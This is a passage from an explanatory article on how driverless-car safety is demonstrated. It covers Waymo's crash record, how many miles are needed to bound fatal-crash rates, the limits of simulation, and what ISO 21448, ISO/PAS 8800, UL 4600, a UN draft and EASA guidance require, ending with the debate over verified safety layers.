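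Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

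Evidence about other operators is more limited. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files driverless crash reports in the United States. It compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage figures but can't show how often any company's cars crash.

Even Waymo's record is limited evidence about its trajectory generator, because the crash rates describe the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and validation layer. A vehicle with a poor generator and an excellent checker could have the same crash rate as one with an excellent generator and no checker. Other drivers also affect the figures. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, including some in which a Waymo car was hit from behind.

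Waymo's crash record combines many software versions because the company keeps retraining its models. A new version could drive worse than the ones that produced the record. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety review to decide whether each release is ready, and uses the crash record only to assess past performance.

The results also apply only to the roads and conditions in the data. The human figures exclude freeways, and the five areas have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

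### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The 3/N bound applies to miles as well as to runs. Human drivers in the United States have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculates that a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Any fatal crash raises the requirement, and so does a stricter target:

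| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles to show at most 1 per 100 million | Miles to show at most 1 per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 3 billion |
| 1 | 474 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 630 million | 6.3 billion |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show that its fatal-crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if there had been no fatal crashes, and its headline figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show that its serious-crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Road data can therefore show a reduction in serious injuries much sooner than a reduction in deaths.

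Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives the total as just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, 300 million miles would take a year and a half, and three billion 15 years. The calculation assumes a constant crash rate, which is doubtful if the software keeps changing.

Simulation is faster, and Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Smaller test sets are useful mainly for comparing models. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super in 913 simulated scenarios, and even a perfect result on that many randomly chosen scenarios would show only that the model fails in less than about 0.3% of all such scenarios.

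### What the standards ask for

Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system for cars meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, a standard that covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a steering command. Meeting the standard does not show that a planner makes good decisions when everything is working properly.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, in the single-number calculation for the post, using four flow steps leads to a collision for about 4% of noise draws, although the computer carries out every step correctly. Developers following the standard identify conditions that could trigger such behaviour, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. They must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A formal proof can contribute evidence, but the standard does not require one.

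ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers following it set safety requirements for the AI component, gather evidence about training data, testing and monitoring in use, and combine these in an argument that the component is safe enough. NVIDIA suggests that the written explanations Alpamayo produces alongside its trajectories can support this work. They may help engineers find the cause of a failure, but a sensible explanation can accompany a dangerous trajectory. NVIDIA found that extra training made explanations and actions 37% more consistent, so the two do not automatically agree.

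UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped to write, sets requirements for the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example of the robot and the post, the main claim might be that the robot collides in fewer than one run in 10,000. Supporting claims would cover the camera, the planner, the brakes and the people who maintain them. The standard lists topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or prescribe a design.

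Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the evidence for these decisions, which comes from simulation, closed-course tests, driving on public roads and tests of individual components. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether the system is safe enough.

A UN working party approved draft international rules for automated driving in January 2026 and sent them to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines a safety case, track and road tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reporting once vehicles are in use. It does not require a formal proof that the planner is safe.

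Aviation regulators give formal methods a larger role. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the model is stable and performs well on new data. Developers can use formal methods to provide some of this evidence. The guidance does not cover fully autonomous systems, so it offers no direct route to approval for an aircraft that flies itself with a diffusion planner.

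| Document | Formal proof | Testing | Structured argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Required | Required, to justify the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Required | Required |
| UL 4600 | Optional | Required as evidence | Required, and the main subject |
| UN draft on automated driving | Not required | Required, on track and road | Required |
| EASA guidance | One accepted form of evidence | Expected | Expected |

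### Whether testing is enough without a verified layer

Developers disagree about whether a learned planner needs a separate safety layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety requirements at its scale of operation. Axios notes that the standards Waymo is urging the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo because of its long head start. The article does not include the test results behind Thirumalai's statement, so outsiders cannot check it.

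The main argument for a verified layer is that road testing alone would take billions of miles to rule out very rare failures, and the result would hold only if the software did not get worse during testing. A runtime-assurance proof avoids this problem because it covers every noise draw and still holds after the company retrains the generator.

Those who consider a safety case sufficient can argue that a proof covers only what engineers have specified, and that nobody can write a complete specification for city traffic. Road tests also capture the effects of sensor errors, wrong assumptions about other drivers, unnecessary braking and hazards that nobody specified.

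A safety case can include a proof about a safety layer as evidence, but people disagree about whether it needs one. A few thousand trials may be enough for a slow robot that can stop safely and whose failures do little harm. For a car, testing can establish an ordinary crash rate but cannot bound the rarest failures in a reasonable time, so the argument for a verified layer is stronger. Waymo's system is in between, with a separate safety layer but no published proof that the layer works.
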